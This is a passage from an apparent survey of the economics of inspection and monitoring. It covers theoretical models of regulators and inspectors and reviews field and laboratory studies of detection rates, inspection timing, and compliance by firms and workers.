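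A regulator who cares only about preventing offences has a weaker motive to inspect than one who collects convictions, because by the time she catches a firm, it has already done the damage. If there were only one period, she would never inspect. If periods are short and starting is costly, she may inspect because a conviction deters later offences, and the same cycles can occur. But in another equilibrium, all firms offend, convictions deter nobody and she never inspects. A regulator may also keep inspecting to learn how common violations are.

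### Why a timetable can keep the inspector inspecting

In both the one-shot game and Dilmé and Garrett's model, some agents must shirk or nobody would inspect. Wagner and Knoepfle (published in 2024 as Achim and Knoepfle) show that full effort is possible even when the principal cannot commit to inspect, if neglect has lasting effects and the agent can see whether the principal inspects. In their model, compliance persists and changes the way quality does in the model of Varas and colleagues, but fines rather than reputation motivate the agent, and he knows whether he is compliant and can report it.

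The effects of neglect last, so occasional visits are enough to deter it. The operator sees each visit, so he also notices when the regulator misses one. He then concludes that she is no longer vigilant and stops working, and the relationship breaks down. If a sound plant is worth much more to her than the visits cost, she will pay $20,000 for a visit even when she expects to find nothing, so that he keeps believing she will come again.

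This threat works poorly with random visits. Suppose that the regulator promises one visit a year on average, as in the earlier reputation example, but never makes any. The operator can't quickly tell that the regulator has broken her promise, because even if she were keeping it, there would be a 37% chance of no visits in the first year and a 5% chance of none in the first three.

She might still be willing to randomise if waiting made her worse off later. Suppose she is meant to choose at random between a visit after four months and one after 12. The later visit postpones the expense, so she will always choose it unless something worse for her follows. She will randomise in equilibrium only if both dates leave her equally well off. But then she would do just as well by always coming after four months. Wagner and Knoepfle show that she can replace the random date with the earliest possible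 one without weakening the agent's incentive to work. Randomising therefore gains her nothing unless she can commit, in which case she need not be indifferent between the dates.

The best equilibrium has two phases. While the operator reports compliance, he pays no fine, and the regulator visits at fixed intervals. If he reports a failure, he pays a fine at a constant rate until he reports that he has fixed it. The regulator stops visiting during this time because he has already admitted what an inspection would reveal. Once he reports compliance again, she resumes the cycle of inspections, which deters him from making that claim too early.

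The fine for a failure that the operator reports must be lower than the penalty for one that the inspector discovers, because he can gamble on the plant recovering before her next visit. Suppose that shocks arrive at a rate of 0.9 a year and, with full effort, each leaves the plant sound 90% of the time. If the plant becomes unsound the day after an inspection and the next one is 8.3 months away, it has a 42% chance of being sound again by then. He will report the failure only if reporting costs him less than the gamble. Many real enforcement schemes similarly reduce penalties for early disclosure. Since even full effort cannot prevent every failure, an honest operator will sometimes pay the fine.

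Self-reporting in this model is useful only if inspections back it up. Wagner and Knoepfle cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can happen without inspections. From the early 2000s, the Federal Aviation Administration increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes caused by a software defect then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on insufficient oversight. The case illustrates the danger of trusting reports alone, but it does not test the model's claim about timetables.

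A principal who wants the savings from random visits needs outside help to make her promise credible. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that one institution could plan the inspections and another carry them out, so that those who would save money by skipping a visit do not decide whether it takes place. The principal could also inspect a random sample of many agents and publish records that anyone can verify. A single operator may go three years without a visit by chance. But if a regulator of 100 plants promises 100 visits a year and makes only 40, the public record will show the shortfall within the year.

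## Inspectors who learn from what they catch, 2022 to 2026

Firms in Dilmé and Garrett's model do not know whether the regulator is inspecting. Regulators, in turn, do not know how much misconduct there is and learn about it mainly by inspecting. New York City used to send inspectors to the worst complaints about illegally divided dwellings, which are a fire hazard, and they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases. After the city began to predict violations from linked municipal records, that share rose above 70%. Che and colleagues cite this case and ask how useful such data are if new records come only from places where the inspector chose to look. The 70% covers only buildings that inspectors visited, so it cannot show how many violations they missed elsewhere.

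### A risk that comes and goes

In their model, the risk of infractions switches between high and low at random times that the principal cannot see. Suppose that small plants in a district can dump hazardous waste only while an illegal haulier is working there. He returns at a rate of once a year when away and leaves at the same rate when present, so he is there half the time. While he is there, the plants hand him three loads a year. Each load that gets through does $100,000 of harm. Patrolling all the time costs the regulator $100,000 a year and stops every load. Patrolling a share y of the time costs y times as much and stops a share y of the loads. When a patrol stops a load, the regulator learns that the haulier is there, but the stop does not drive him away.

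Let p be the regulator's belief that he is there. During a short spell dt, he may return if he was away, which raises p by ρ_L × (1 − p) × dt, or leave if he was there, which lowers it by ρ_H × p × dt. A patrol that stops nothing is also weak evidence that he is away, just as a lack of recognition was evidence of inattention in Halac and Prat's model. If infractions arrive at rate λ × x in the risky state, Bayes' rule lowers p by p × (1 − p) × λ × x × y × dt. Between detections, the belief therefore changes at a rate of

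dp/dt = ρ_L × (1 − p) − ρ_H × p − p × (1 − p) × λ × x × y,

which in the example is 1 − 2p − 3p(1 − p)y. A stopped load raises p to one at once. If the regulator stops patrolling, p drifts towards 1/2. If she patrols all the time and stops nothing, it falls towards 0.23 but no further, since the haulier could always have just returned.

### Why short-sighted use of data gains nothing

A regulator who ignores her records always assumes a 50% chance that the haulier is there. She expects 1.5 loads a year, or $150,000 of harm, so she patrols all the time, which costs $100,000 a year. Che and colleagues call this the static policy.

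Under the myopic policy, she keeps her belief p up to date but considers only the present. She therefore patrols when the harm this prevents, p × λ × x, exceeds its cost, c. In units of $100,000, c is 1 and λ × x is 3, so she patrols whenever p is above 1/3. Once p reaches 1/3, it stays there, because it would rise if she stopped patrolling and fall if she patrolled all the time. The patrol intensity y that holds p at 1/3 solves 1/3 = (2/3) × y, so y = 1/2. In practice, she would switch her patrols on and off in quick succession.

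The model implies that after stopping a load, the inspector patrols all the time for ten months, and the ten months start again if she stops another. There is a 22% chance that she stops nothing in that time, in which case she patrols half the time until her next detection. On average she patrols 73% of the time, and the harm from the loads she misses exactly offsets the $27,000 a year that this saves.

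When p is above 1/3, she patrols all the time and pays $100,000 a year. When p is 1/3, each hour of patrol costs as much as the harm it prevents, so patrols and missed loads together still cost her $100,000 a year, however much she patrols. Skipping patrols would save money only if p were below 1/3, and in the long run it never is, because she stops gathering the evidence that would lower it that far. Che and colleagues prove that the myopic and static policies always cost the same in the long run.

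This equivalence can fail when outsiders send tips. Suppose witnesses report a share w of the loads that patrols miss, too late to prevent the harm. The regulator then learns something from silence even without patrolling. When her belief is 1/3, it keeps falling without patrols if w is more than 1/2, and the patrols she skips then save money. If witnesses report 80% of missed loads, the myopic policy costs $92,000 a year instead of $100,000. If patrols are so expensive that a regulator who ignored her data would never patrol, any flow of tips helps, because she can use it to decide when to start. New York's inspectors received complaints from the public, so their data may have been valuable even if the city used them short-sightedly.

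### Looking when it does not pay

The optimal policy accounts for what a patrol may reveal, and its cutoff is lower than a short-sighted regulator's. In the example, a very patient regulator would patrol all the time until her belief fell to 0.287, then hold it there by patrolling 70% of the time. At that belief, a year of patrols costs $100,000 and prevents only $86,000 of harm, so each patrol she skips saves money. To get her belief that low, she has to keep patrolling at beliefs where a short-sighted regulator would already have cut back.

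| Regulator | Average time on patrol | Cost of patrols | Harm from missed loads | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores her data | 100% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Uses them myopically | 73% | $73,000 | $27,000 | $100,000 |
| Uses them optimally | 87% | $87,000 | $11,000 | $98,000 |
| Can see whether the haulier is there | 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Even the best use of the data gains the inspector only 2%, while seeing the haulier directly would halve her costs. The gain is small because she has to pay for almost all the patrols to learn when she could do without them.

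If patrols cost half as much, the myopic cutoff would be 1/6. The belief never falls that far in the long run, so all three policies would have her patrol all the time. If loads are rare enough, all three eventually have her stop patrolling for good. Data matter only between these extremes. At 1.8 loads a year, for example, neither the static nor the myopic regulator patrols in the long run, and harm is $90,000 a year. Even after finding nothing for a long while, a very patient regulator still patrols a fifth of the time, which reduces the total to $88,000.

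For a regulator with one patrol and many districts, Che and colleagues suggest ranking the districts by their Whittle index, the patrol cost at which she would be indifferent between patrolling a district and leaving it alone. She sends the patrol to the district with the highest index and divides its time if several are tied. A district's index falls while patrols find nothing there and may rise while it goes unpatrolled. The rule is nearly optimal, though not exactly so, if there are many districts and some further conditions hold.

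### When agents respond to the monitoring

So far the number of loads has been fixed. Now suppose the haulier makes six offers a year, each to a different plant, and a plant accepts with probability x. Dumping a load saves the plant $45,000, but the plant pays a $55,000 fine if the regulator stops the load. It therefore dumps only if it expects the regulator to be patrolling less than 82% of the time (45/55). A plant with an offer knows the haulier is there, but it cannot see the regulator's records. The regulator cannot commit to a level of patrols.

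Under the static policy, the model is the one-shot inspection game. Plants accept a third of the offers, which makes patrols just worth their cost, and the regulator patrols 82% of the time. The myopic regulator deters less dumping. If plants accepted only a third of the offers, her belief would settle at 1/2, where patrols only break even, and she would stop patrolling. Plants have to accept half the offers before her cutoff is low enough for her to patrol as much as deterrence requires. The optimal regulator patrols more at any given number of loads because she also wants the information patrols provide. Plants foresee this and dump less, so her interest in information partly makes up for her inability to commit to patrolling.

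The model gives the following results for the example, with a very patient regulator in the third row.

| Regulator | Offers accepted, fine of $55,000 | Her total cost per year | Offers accepted, fine of $110,000 | Her total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores her data | 33% | $100,000 | 33% | $100,000 |
| Uses them myopically | 50% | $100,000 | 37% | $100,000 |
| Uses them optimally | 39% | $96,000 | 30% | $88,000 |
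| Can commit to a fixed intensity | 0% | $82,000 | 0% | $41,000 |

Che and colleagues prove that the optimal policy leads to fewer infractions than the myopic one if opportunities are frequent enough. It does not always lead to fewer infractions than a policy that ignores the data, as the lower-fine column shows. In both cases, commitment is worth much more to the regulator than learning.

They also argue that only an optimal learner can reduce infractions by raising the fine, because a myopic regulator responds by monitoring less. The claim about the myopic regulator conflicts with their equilibrium condition, in which the cutoff that deters agents depends on the fine. In the example, doubling the fine under the myopic policy reduces the share of offers accepted from 50% to 37%. However, the regulator's total cost stays the same, because it always equals the cost of patrolling all the time.

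The benefit of learning disappears if plants see the same records as the regulator, because they then adjust to her belief at every moment. Just after she has stopped a load, they accept one offer in six, and when her belief has fallen to 1/3, they accept half. At either belief she expects one load a year, so patrols are just worth their cost and a better estimate of p would not change what she does. All three policies cost $100,000 a year in this case. An agency that learns from its detections therefore has a reason to keep its records private.

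### Tests that a bad agent can fake

Agents can also make the evidence less reliable. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, a principal must decide whether to hire or dismiss an agent on probation, who may be good or bad. The agent sees how she is testing him before he chooses his effort. A good agent always works, while a bad one prefers to shirk but can imitate a good one at a cost.

Suppose keeping a chemist on probation costs a company $20,000 a year. A permanent post is worth $300,000 to the chemist, and dismissal costs him $100,000. The company gains $400,000 from hiring a good chemist and loses $400,000 from hiring a bad one. A bad chemist needs to put in effort worth $200,000 a year to imitate a good one. Both sides discount at 50% a year because the project may not last.

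The company can look for successes, which only a working chemist produces, or for blunders, which only a shirking one makes. By assumption, a success leads to hiring and a blunder to dismissal. Let s be the rate at which a working chemist passes, f the rate at which a shirking one fails, and V the value of the bad chemist's current position. If H is the value of being hired and D that of being dismissed, imitation gains him s × (H − V) a year from possible passes and saves him f × (V − D) in possible failures. He shirks if

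s × (H − V) + f × (V − D) ≤ c,

where c is the cost of imitation. The company needs this to hold. If the bad chemist imitates the good one, both produce the same results and the test reveals nothing. The momentary compliance condition required detection to be frequent enough to make the agent work. Here a similar inequality limits how intensively the company can test, because it learns only if a bad chemist shirks.

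| Value of the position to a bad chemist | Highest rate if it looks only for successes | Highest rate if it looks only for blunders |
|---|---|---|
| −$90,000 | 0.51 a year | 20 a year |
| −$50,000 | 0.57 a year | 4 a year |
| −$25,000 | 0.62 a year | 2.7 a year |

A bad chemist who is close to dismissal has little to lose, so even an intensive search for blunders will not make him imitate. As his prospects improve, the limit on searching for blunders tightens and the limit on searching for successes loosens. The constraint and the company's gain are both linear in s and f, so the company puts all its effort into whichever kind of evidence gains it more per unit of the constraint used up. Che and colleagues' regulator looks less when she already believes the risk is low, while this company tests less when testing would change the behaviour it wants to observe.

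In the example, the company hires the chemist at once if it is more than about 65% sure that he is good. Between 39% and 65%, it looks only for successes, and its belief falls if it finds none. Below 39%, it looks only for blunders, and its belief rises if it finds none. It dismisses him without a test only if its belief is close to zero. If testing produces no result, its belief eventually reaches 39%. The company then looks for both successes and blunders, each at a rate of 0.5 a year, and finding neither no longer changes its belief. It continues this way until a result arrives, which takes two years on average.

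The company therefore eventually classifies everyone it puts on probation correctly, and its choice of test determines who has to wait. If the company starts at a belief of 60%, a good chemist may pass within weeks, but a bad one cannot fail for the first 17 months because nobody is looking for blunders. At beliefs below 39%, good chemists wait longer.

Because bad chemists can imitate good ones, the company does not keep looking for successes until it gives up and dismisses a good chemist who has been unlucky. It would sometimes do so if imitation were impossible. As dismissal approaches, a bad chemist has less to lose, so the company can search intensively for blunders instead. The drawback of this accuracy is that the company takes longer to decide, or decides at once in cases where a test would have been useful.

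Commitment changes the result because it lets the company keep testing after it would prefer to decide. Cetemen and Dilmé show that if the company does not decide at once, it should keep its tests constant. One option is to look for successes forever at a rate of c/H, or 0.67 a year for the chemist, and never dismiss anyone, whereas a manager without commitment would dismiss a chemist who stayed silent. Because a bad chemist then has nothing to fear from waiting, the company can search more intensively for successes. If it initially gives the chemist even odds of being good, this policy is worth $86,000 to it, compared with $82,000 without commitment. The other option, which is better if the company starts out pessimistic, is to look for blunders as hard as possible but hire only after a success. The company then holds off even when a chemist who has made no blunders is almost certainly good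 and a manager without commitment would hire him.

The rule that the principal must act on results is a limited form of commitment. Cetemen and Dilmé report that if she could ignore them, the same equilibria would still exist for some parameter values, but for others she and the agent would have to randomise.

### What firms learn from silence

An agent can also learn about the inspector from the absence of audits. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2026) considers a firm that does not know whether its inspector is constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector audits in any period with a low fixed probability, while a functioning one can choose a higher probability by making more effort. The firm sees whether an audit takes place, and the relationship ends if an audit exposes a violation.

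In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits with 2% probability and a functioning inspector at full effort audits with 80% probability. A firm that commits a violation gains 1 if it goes undetected and loses 4 if an audit exposes it. An audit exposes a violation 90% of the time, so a firm that cares only about the current period complies if the chance of an audit is at least 22%. Suppose the firm initially gives the inspector even odds of being constrained and expects full effort from a functioning one. It then expects an audit with 41% probability and complies. After one period without an audit, it puts the probability that the inspector is constrained at 83% and the chance of an audit at 15%, so it violates.

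Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. The functioning inspector is now trying as hard as possible because violations are common, but the firm cannot see this, and each further missed audit makes it more confident. A principal who promises random visits but cannot prove that she is making them has a similar problem. A clean audit can end the trap, because the firm learns that the inspector can still act and the inspector becomes more inclined to believe that the firm is honest.

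Firms that value the future have more to lose from detection, so it takes more missed audits to tempt them to violate. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, two missed audits would be enough to tempt the firm in the example if it could be sure that a functioning inspector would make full effort. Without that certainty, Lukyanov can guarantee the trap in every equilibrium only after 575 missed audits in a row, or 9,892 at a discount factor of 0.99. The last two figures are upper bounds that come from the method of proof, not predictions of how soon a real firm would start to violate.

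In the model, spending on the weakest inspectors may improve compliance. If the constrained inspector's audit probability rises from 2% to 10% and the functioning one's falls from 80% to 72%, the average is still 41%. But after one missed audit, the firm expects a 25% chance of an audit next time instead of 15%, so a short-sighted firm would continue to comply.

### Agents who test their monitor

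The inspector in Lukyanov's model knows her own capacity, but in *Monitoring with career concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2022), neither the monitor nor the agent knows whether the monitor is still competent. Only a competent monitor can produce evidence of shirking, and her competence may decay unless she invests in maintaining it. Whenever the agent shirks and no evidence appears, both become more pessimistic about her competence.

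Suppose a competent monitor would catch a shirking agent at an average rate of once a year, and the monitor and the agent both initially think there is an 80% chance that she is competent. If she maintains her skills, a year of unpunished shirking lowers this probability to 60%, and two years lower it to 35%. The agent then has less reason to fear punishment, and the monitor has less reason to invest in an ability she has probably lost. A forward-looking agent anticipates these effects and shirks partly to bring them about.

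A draft of the paper, Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020), describes how such a relationship declines. At first the monitor's reputation is so good that the agent does not shirk. Because she is rewarded for detections and has nothing to detect, she neglects her skills, and her reputation slowly falls. Once the agent begins to shirk, the monitor starts to invest in her skills, but she eventually gives up if she still catches nothing. She could deter him forever by maintaining her skills, but doing so is not in her interest. Her investment can even encourage shirking, because an agent who expects her skills to decay has a reason to wait until shirking is safer, and he loses that reason if she maintains them.

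Term limits reduce shirking in this model, because an agent gains little by discouraging a monitor who will soon leave. They also limit corruption, since monitors who have served a long time without catching anyone become willing to take bribes to hide evidence. In the draft, having one monitor oversee several agents also helps if she can punish each individually, because each agent would rather let the others take the risk of testing her. If she can only punish the whole group, the agents shirk more, because each bears only part of the punishment he risks.

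## Field and laboratory evidence on detection rates and timing

The momentary compliance condition, q × L ≥ g, implies that agents shirk less when the detection rate q is higher or when they lose more from being caught (L). Researchers have tested both predictions, and some have compared inspections on known dates with surprise ones. Few experiments change the detection rate alone, because an inspection can also teach agents something, annoy them or change what they expect of the next one.

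### Catching more and losing more

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor, 2002) reports one of the closest tests, at a telephone fundraising company. The company paid callers for the pledges they reported, so callers could gain by inventing pledges, and it phoned some donors back to check. The researchers varied how much of this cheating the company appeared to catch. Many callers cheated more when the apparent detection rate fell, as the condition predicts, but a substantial share did not respond. The callers who responded had a less positive attitude to their employer, according to the summary in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020).

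Guilt or loyalty may have outweighed the money for the callers who did not respond, in which case g was negative and they did not need monitoring. An employer who cannot tell the two groups apart has to monitor both.

Other studies examine changes in what workers stand to lose if caught, rather than in the detection rate. Cetemen and Dilmé cite Ichino and Riphahn, who found that Italian bank employees were absent more often once they had gained protection from dismissal, and Jacob, who found that teachers on probation were absent less often once they became easier to dismiss. Both results fit the idea that a job deters shirking only if the worker can lose it. However, absence is an imperfect measure of shirking, since some of the additional absences may be by sick employees who previously came to work for fear of dismissal.

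### What changes after an inspection

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for the fall in injury rates and from about 8% to 40% for the fall in costs. The researchers found no evidence of lost jobs or sales.

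The inspections were random, but the comparison was not fully random, according to a U.S. Department of Labor review of the study. The researchers did not have the list from which the state drew the inspected firms, so they had to choose a comparison group by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible, but the department still rated the evidence as moderate.

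Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction, which is similar in size to the earlier finding.

The simplest Poisson model does not predict this decline in injuries. When inspections arrive at a known constant rate, a past visit does not change the chance of another, so inspected and uninspected employers have the same reason to comply. The decline must come from something the model leaves out. Inspectors may have made employers repair dangerous equipment, or employers may have learned that inspections were more likely or more thorough than they had thought. The second explanation is closer to the models in which convictions change beliefs about the regulator.

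These comparisons also miss the main effect in the theory, which is that the prospect of an inspection makes everyone more careful. The inspected and uninspected workplaces presumably faced much the same chance of inspection beforehand. If that prevented many injuries, it did so in both groups, and the difference between them does not measure the reduction.

### Which plants to inspect

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure the effect of raising the inspection rate for some plants and leaving it unchanged for others. According to J-PAL, a research centre that ran the fieldwork, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received additional inspections between 2009 and 2011, and the other 479 were the comparison group. The regulator guaranteed each treated plant an inspection in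 the first quarter of the year and inspected it again with a probability of 66% in each of the other three. Treated plants therefore averaged about three inspections a year, more than twice as many as the comparison group.

Compliance improved only slightly. Doubling the inspection rate doubles the expected penalty only if the added inspections are as likely to lead to punishment as the existing ones, and here they were less likely to. The added inspections went to plants chosen at random, whereas the regulator's own inspectors had concentrated on plants they suspected. Half the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while those expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random inspections therefore found fewer extreme violators. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities, but it used these punishments selectively because they are costly.

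Duflo and her co-authors estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of randomly assigned ones. This estimate comes from simulations, not directly from the experiment, and it assumes that the regulator uses its discretion to reduce pollution as much as possible. It would therefore be less reliable for an agency whose inspectors choose plants for other reasons, such as bribes. Even in Gujarat, the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty.

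Johnson and colleagues similarly concluded that inspectors of American workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting those where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Visiting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many, which is useful because injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

The theoretical case for random inspection concerns timing, so these results do not contradict it. In both studies, "random" means that the regulator chose sites without using what she knew about them. She can inspect the dirtiest plants ten times as often as the cleanest and still keep every date secret.

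### Watching workers who can quit

In *Money or Monitoring* (2025), Cai, Luo and Wang report an experiment that varied both pay and monitoring at a Chinese electric car manufacturer, where production workers are organised into small stations. The researchers selected 79 stations with recently hired workers and had the company's monitoring staff make additional visits to 40% of these stations for six weeks. During these visits, the monitors rated each worker on a form.

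The monitoring team had been visiting each station 1.83 times a week, and the experiment added 0.76 visits. That is 42% more visits by this team but only about 7% more visits overall, since managers, engineers and other staff also checked on the stations, bringing the total to about 11 visits a week. Even so, the workers' monthly evaluation scores rose by 3.1 points from an average of 81.3, a difference significant at the 5% level. The gains came mainly in quality and safety, and working hours did not change.

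Deterrence may not be the main reason for the improvement. The company's fines for poor work ranged from 5 to 260 yuan, while a new worker earned around 3,400 yuan a month. Cai and her co-authors think the monitors' specific guidance probably helped. The team managers who awarded the scores also recorded the monitoring visits each week, so they could have known which stations were getting more attention.

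Workers at the monitored stations were about 12% less likely to stay with the company until the end of the year. The difference appeared within about a week. Those who left were not noticeably worse workers than those who stayed, so losing them did not benefit the company. Recruiting and training replacements made the additional monitoring cost more than it was worth.

The Shapiro–Stiglitz model omits this cost because honest workers in it do not mind being watched. Including it would matter because turnover raises the wage needed to deter shirking. In the earlier example, with a turnover rate of 0.15, a discount rate of 0.05 and a detection rate of 2, the wage premium was 10% of the cost of effort. If closer monitoring raises the detection rate to 2.2 but also raises turnover to 0.18, the premium increases to 10.5%, and the employer pays more for both monitoring and wages.

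The company also gave some new workers a bonus of 1,600 yuan, almost half a month's pay. Some learned of it with their job offer, and others only after a month at work. The first group worked 16 to 21 more hours a month than workers without a bonus, and the second group 30 to 33 more, but neither did better work. Both groups were more likely to stay. However, workers had to repay the bonus if they left before the end of December, which is also when the researchers measured retention. In this respect the bonus resembled a bond more than a permanent wage premium, which weakens the retention result as support for the theory of high wages.

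Receiving the bonus did not significantly change the effect of monitoring. In the theory, pay and monitoring are substitutes, which suggests that monitoring should have less effect on workers who have more to lose. The experiment was a weak test of this prediction because, with only 79 stations, it could easily have missed a moderate interaction, and because a one-time bonus adds little to the value of keeping the job after December.

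### When the agent knows the schedule

Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors run only once every six days, on publicly known dates. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure air quality on the other days as well. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days because pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the area risked violating the standard.

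The monitor measures only the pollution present on the day it runs, so a known schedule leaves polluters undeterred on five days out of six. If the authority chose one day in six at random and kept it secret, polluters would face a 17% risk of being monitored every day. As with Lazear's speeding patrols, that risk would deter only those who would lose at least six times as much from a bad reading as they gain from a day's pollution. If nobody stood to lose that much, random monitoring would measure pollution more accurately but deter no one.

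The agent in this case may be a city instead of a single plant, because the law classifies whole areas as meeting the standard or not. Zou found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) warned that air pollution may be underreported. According to Oil & Gas Watch, fine particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors on a three-day cycle were off, and about 4% higher when some daily monitors went down. Daily monitors have no published days off, so something other than the schedule may explain part of the 9% difference. Air was also worse on average during offline periods at nearly 36% of the intermittent sites. That share is weak evidence unless it counts only sizeable differences, since chance alone would make the air slightly worse at about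 half of all sites. The inspector general's office said its analyses did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

The air quality studies compare monitored with unmonitored days, but they do not show the effect of an unpredictable schedule. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested that effect in a randomised experiment with Chilean vendors who sold illegally caught hake. Government inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, and the researchers also varied how often the inspectors came. Mystery shoppers checked every day whether the vendors were still selling the fish, so the measure of compliance did not depend on what the inspectors found.

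Unpredictable visits reduced illegal fish sales more than predictable ones, but visiting more often made enforcement less effective. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, frequent visits helped vendors learn the inspectors' routines faster and become better at hiding or freezing the fish. The researchers had expected frequent visits to stop vendors from moving their sales to other days or nearby markets.

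In most of the models, raising the inspection rate m raises the detection rate q in proportion, because the chance p that a visit exposes shirking stays the same. If vendors learn from each visit, p falls as m rises. Suppose two visits a month each have a 50% chance of exposing illegal sales, and doubling the visits teaches vendors enough to reduce this chance to 20%. The detection rate then falls from 1 to 0.8 a month. A regulator who judged her work by the number of visits would not notice the problem, and fewer detections could look like better compliance.

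In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) reported that a cheaper policy in Chile, a campaign to inform consumers, achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. The campaign was almost as cost-effective as that scheme and easier to run, and the government chose to expand it.

The Chilean experiment supports surprise visits, but it does not test the theory's more exact claim that a constant hazard rate is best under certain conditions. A regulator could test this by making the same average number of visits to two groups of firms, with exponentially distributed gaps between visits in one group and a quiet period followed by random visits in the other. She would also need to measure effort in each week since the last visit without relying on her own inspections. The study of American nursing homes by Gandhi and colleagues comes closer to this test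 than the experiments above because it tracks effort through the inspection cycle. Cetemen and Dilmé note that existing findings do not show how the principal chooses the kind and intensity of monitoring over time when the agent can manipulate the evidence.

### Inspectors in uniform and in plain clothes

Bus passengers can also react to an inspection after it has begun, if they see the inspector coming. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, studied 178,686 fare inspections in 2025 at PostAuto, the largest regional bus operator in Switzerland. Plainclothes inspectors caught 0.61 passengers without a valid ticket per hour, and uniformed inspectors caught 0.41.

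The company did not assign uniforms at random. For example, uniformed inspectors worked more often on lines with larger populations and more season tickets. After adjusting for such differences, Wallimann and his co-authors estimated that wearing a uniform reduced detections by 0.156 an hour, about a quarter of the average, with a standard error of 0.027. They could not rule out unrecorded differences in the inspectors' experience or in local conditions.

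Fewer detections can mean less shirking or more successful evasion, and the two can't be distinguished from the number of detections alone. Some passengers may buy a ticket when they see an inspector's uniform, and others may get off the bus. Inspectors checked about as many passengers per hour whether or not they wore uniforms, so the uniforms probably didn't just slow them down.

The researchers also calculated which type of inspection would catch the most people on each line at each time, and found that it was plain-clothes inspection in 92% of cases. Choosing inspections this way makes sense for an operator who wants to collect fines, which are 100 francs for a first offence, but it may not if the operator wants people to pay their fares. The calculation counts only people caught, so the result would be zero on a bus where every passenger had a ticket. Uniforms might also persuade passengers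 to pay on later trips, an effect that Wallimann and colleagues did not measure.

On the other hand, if all inspectors wore uniforms, passengers who saw none could travel without a ticket and pay only when an inspector appeared. In the PostAuto data, inspectors wore plain clothes in 93% of the observations, so a passenger who saw no uniform learned almost nothing about whether an inspector was present. Uniforms may therefore do little harm to deterrence when only a few inspectors wear them, but could do a great deal if all of them did.

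### Higher fines in the laboratory

Tsebelis's claim that higher fines reduce inspections but not violations is hard to test in the field, because governments that raise fines often change enforcement as well. In a laboratory, the experimenter can change the fine alone. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, let some participants steal money and others pay to inspect them. When the punishment was heavier, inspectors inspected less, as Tsebelis predicted, but participants also stole less, as Becker would have expected.

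A small departure from equilibrium is enough to produce this result. In the earlier inspection game, the regulator responds to a doubling of the penalty to $6 million by cutting the chance of an inspection from 20% to 10%. If she underestimates the operator's reaction and cuts it only to 15%, the expected penalty is $900,000. This is more than the $600,000 he gains from neglect, so he complies. The higher fine continues to reduce violations as long as inspectors cut inspections by less than the equilibrium amount.

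A one- or two-hour experiment may exaggerate how long this takes. A government agency can adjust its budget and staff over many years, and a finance ministry that sees few violations has a good reason to cut both. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about the immediate effect of a higher fine than about its eventual effect.

### When monitoring reduces willing effort

All the models assume that an agent cares whether the principal watches him only because he might be punished. Some psychologists and economists object that he may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and stop doing what he would have done willingly, an effect economists call crowding out.

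Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested the objection in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent received 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a gift of at least 10 points. Agents gave about 23 points on average when the choice was free and 17.5 when the principal set the minimum. Purely selfish agents would have given 0 and 10, so a principal facing them should always set the minimum. Most principals anticipated how agents would actually respond and did not set it.

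The experiment shows that control can backfire, but its form of control differs from inspection. The minimum was enforced with certainty and ruled out only the worst behaviour. The agent could not gain by evading it, and the principal learned nothing about the agent's behaviour above it. An inspection rate, by contrast, can give the agent a reason to exert full effort. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with other groups of students and generally found smaller hidden costs of control, usually too small to make control a bad choice.

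The experiment in Dickinson and Villeval's *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (2008) is closer to the models. Participants performed a real task under varying monitoring intensity. Most agents worked harder when the principal monitored them more. Crowding out appeared only above a certain intensity, and a personal link between principal and agent was important for it to occur.

The momentary condition can account for both effects if monitoring raises the agent's gain from shirking as well as the detection rate. Consider a plant operator who gains $600,000 by neglecting the plant but feels some loyalty to the regulator. Suppose guilt lowers his net gain, g, to $500,000, a caught operator loses $550,000, and q is 1. He complies. If the regulator raises q to 1.05 and he resents it enough to lose his loyalty, the expected loss rises to $577,500 a year but g returns to $600,000, so he starts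 to shirk. At a q of 1.1 he complies again because the expected loss, $605,000, exceeds g. Only the moderate increase in monitoring backfires here, whereas Dickinson and Villeval found crowding out at high intensities, so resentment may build up gradually instead of appearing at once.

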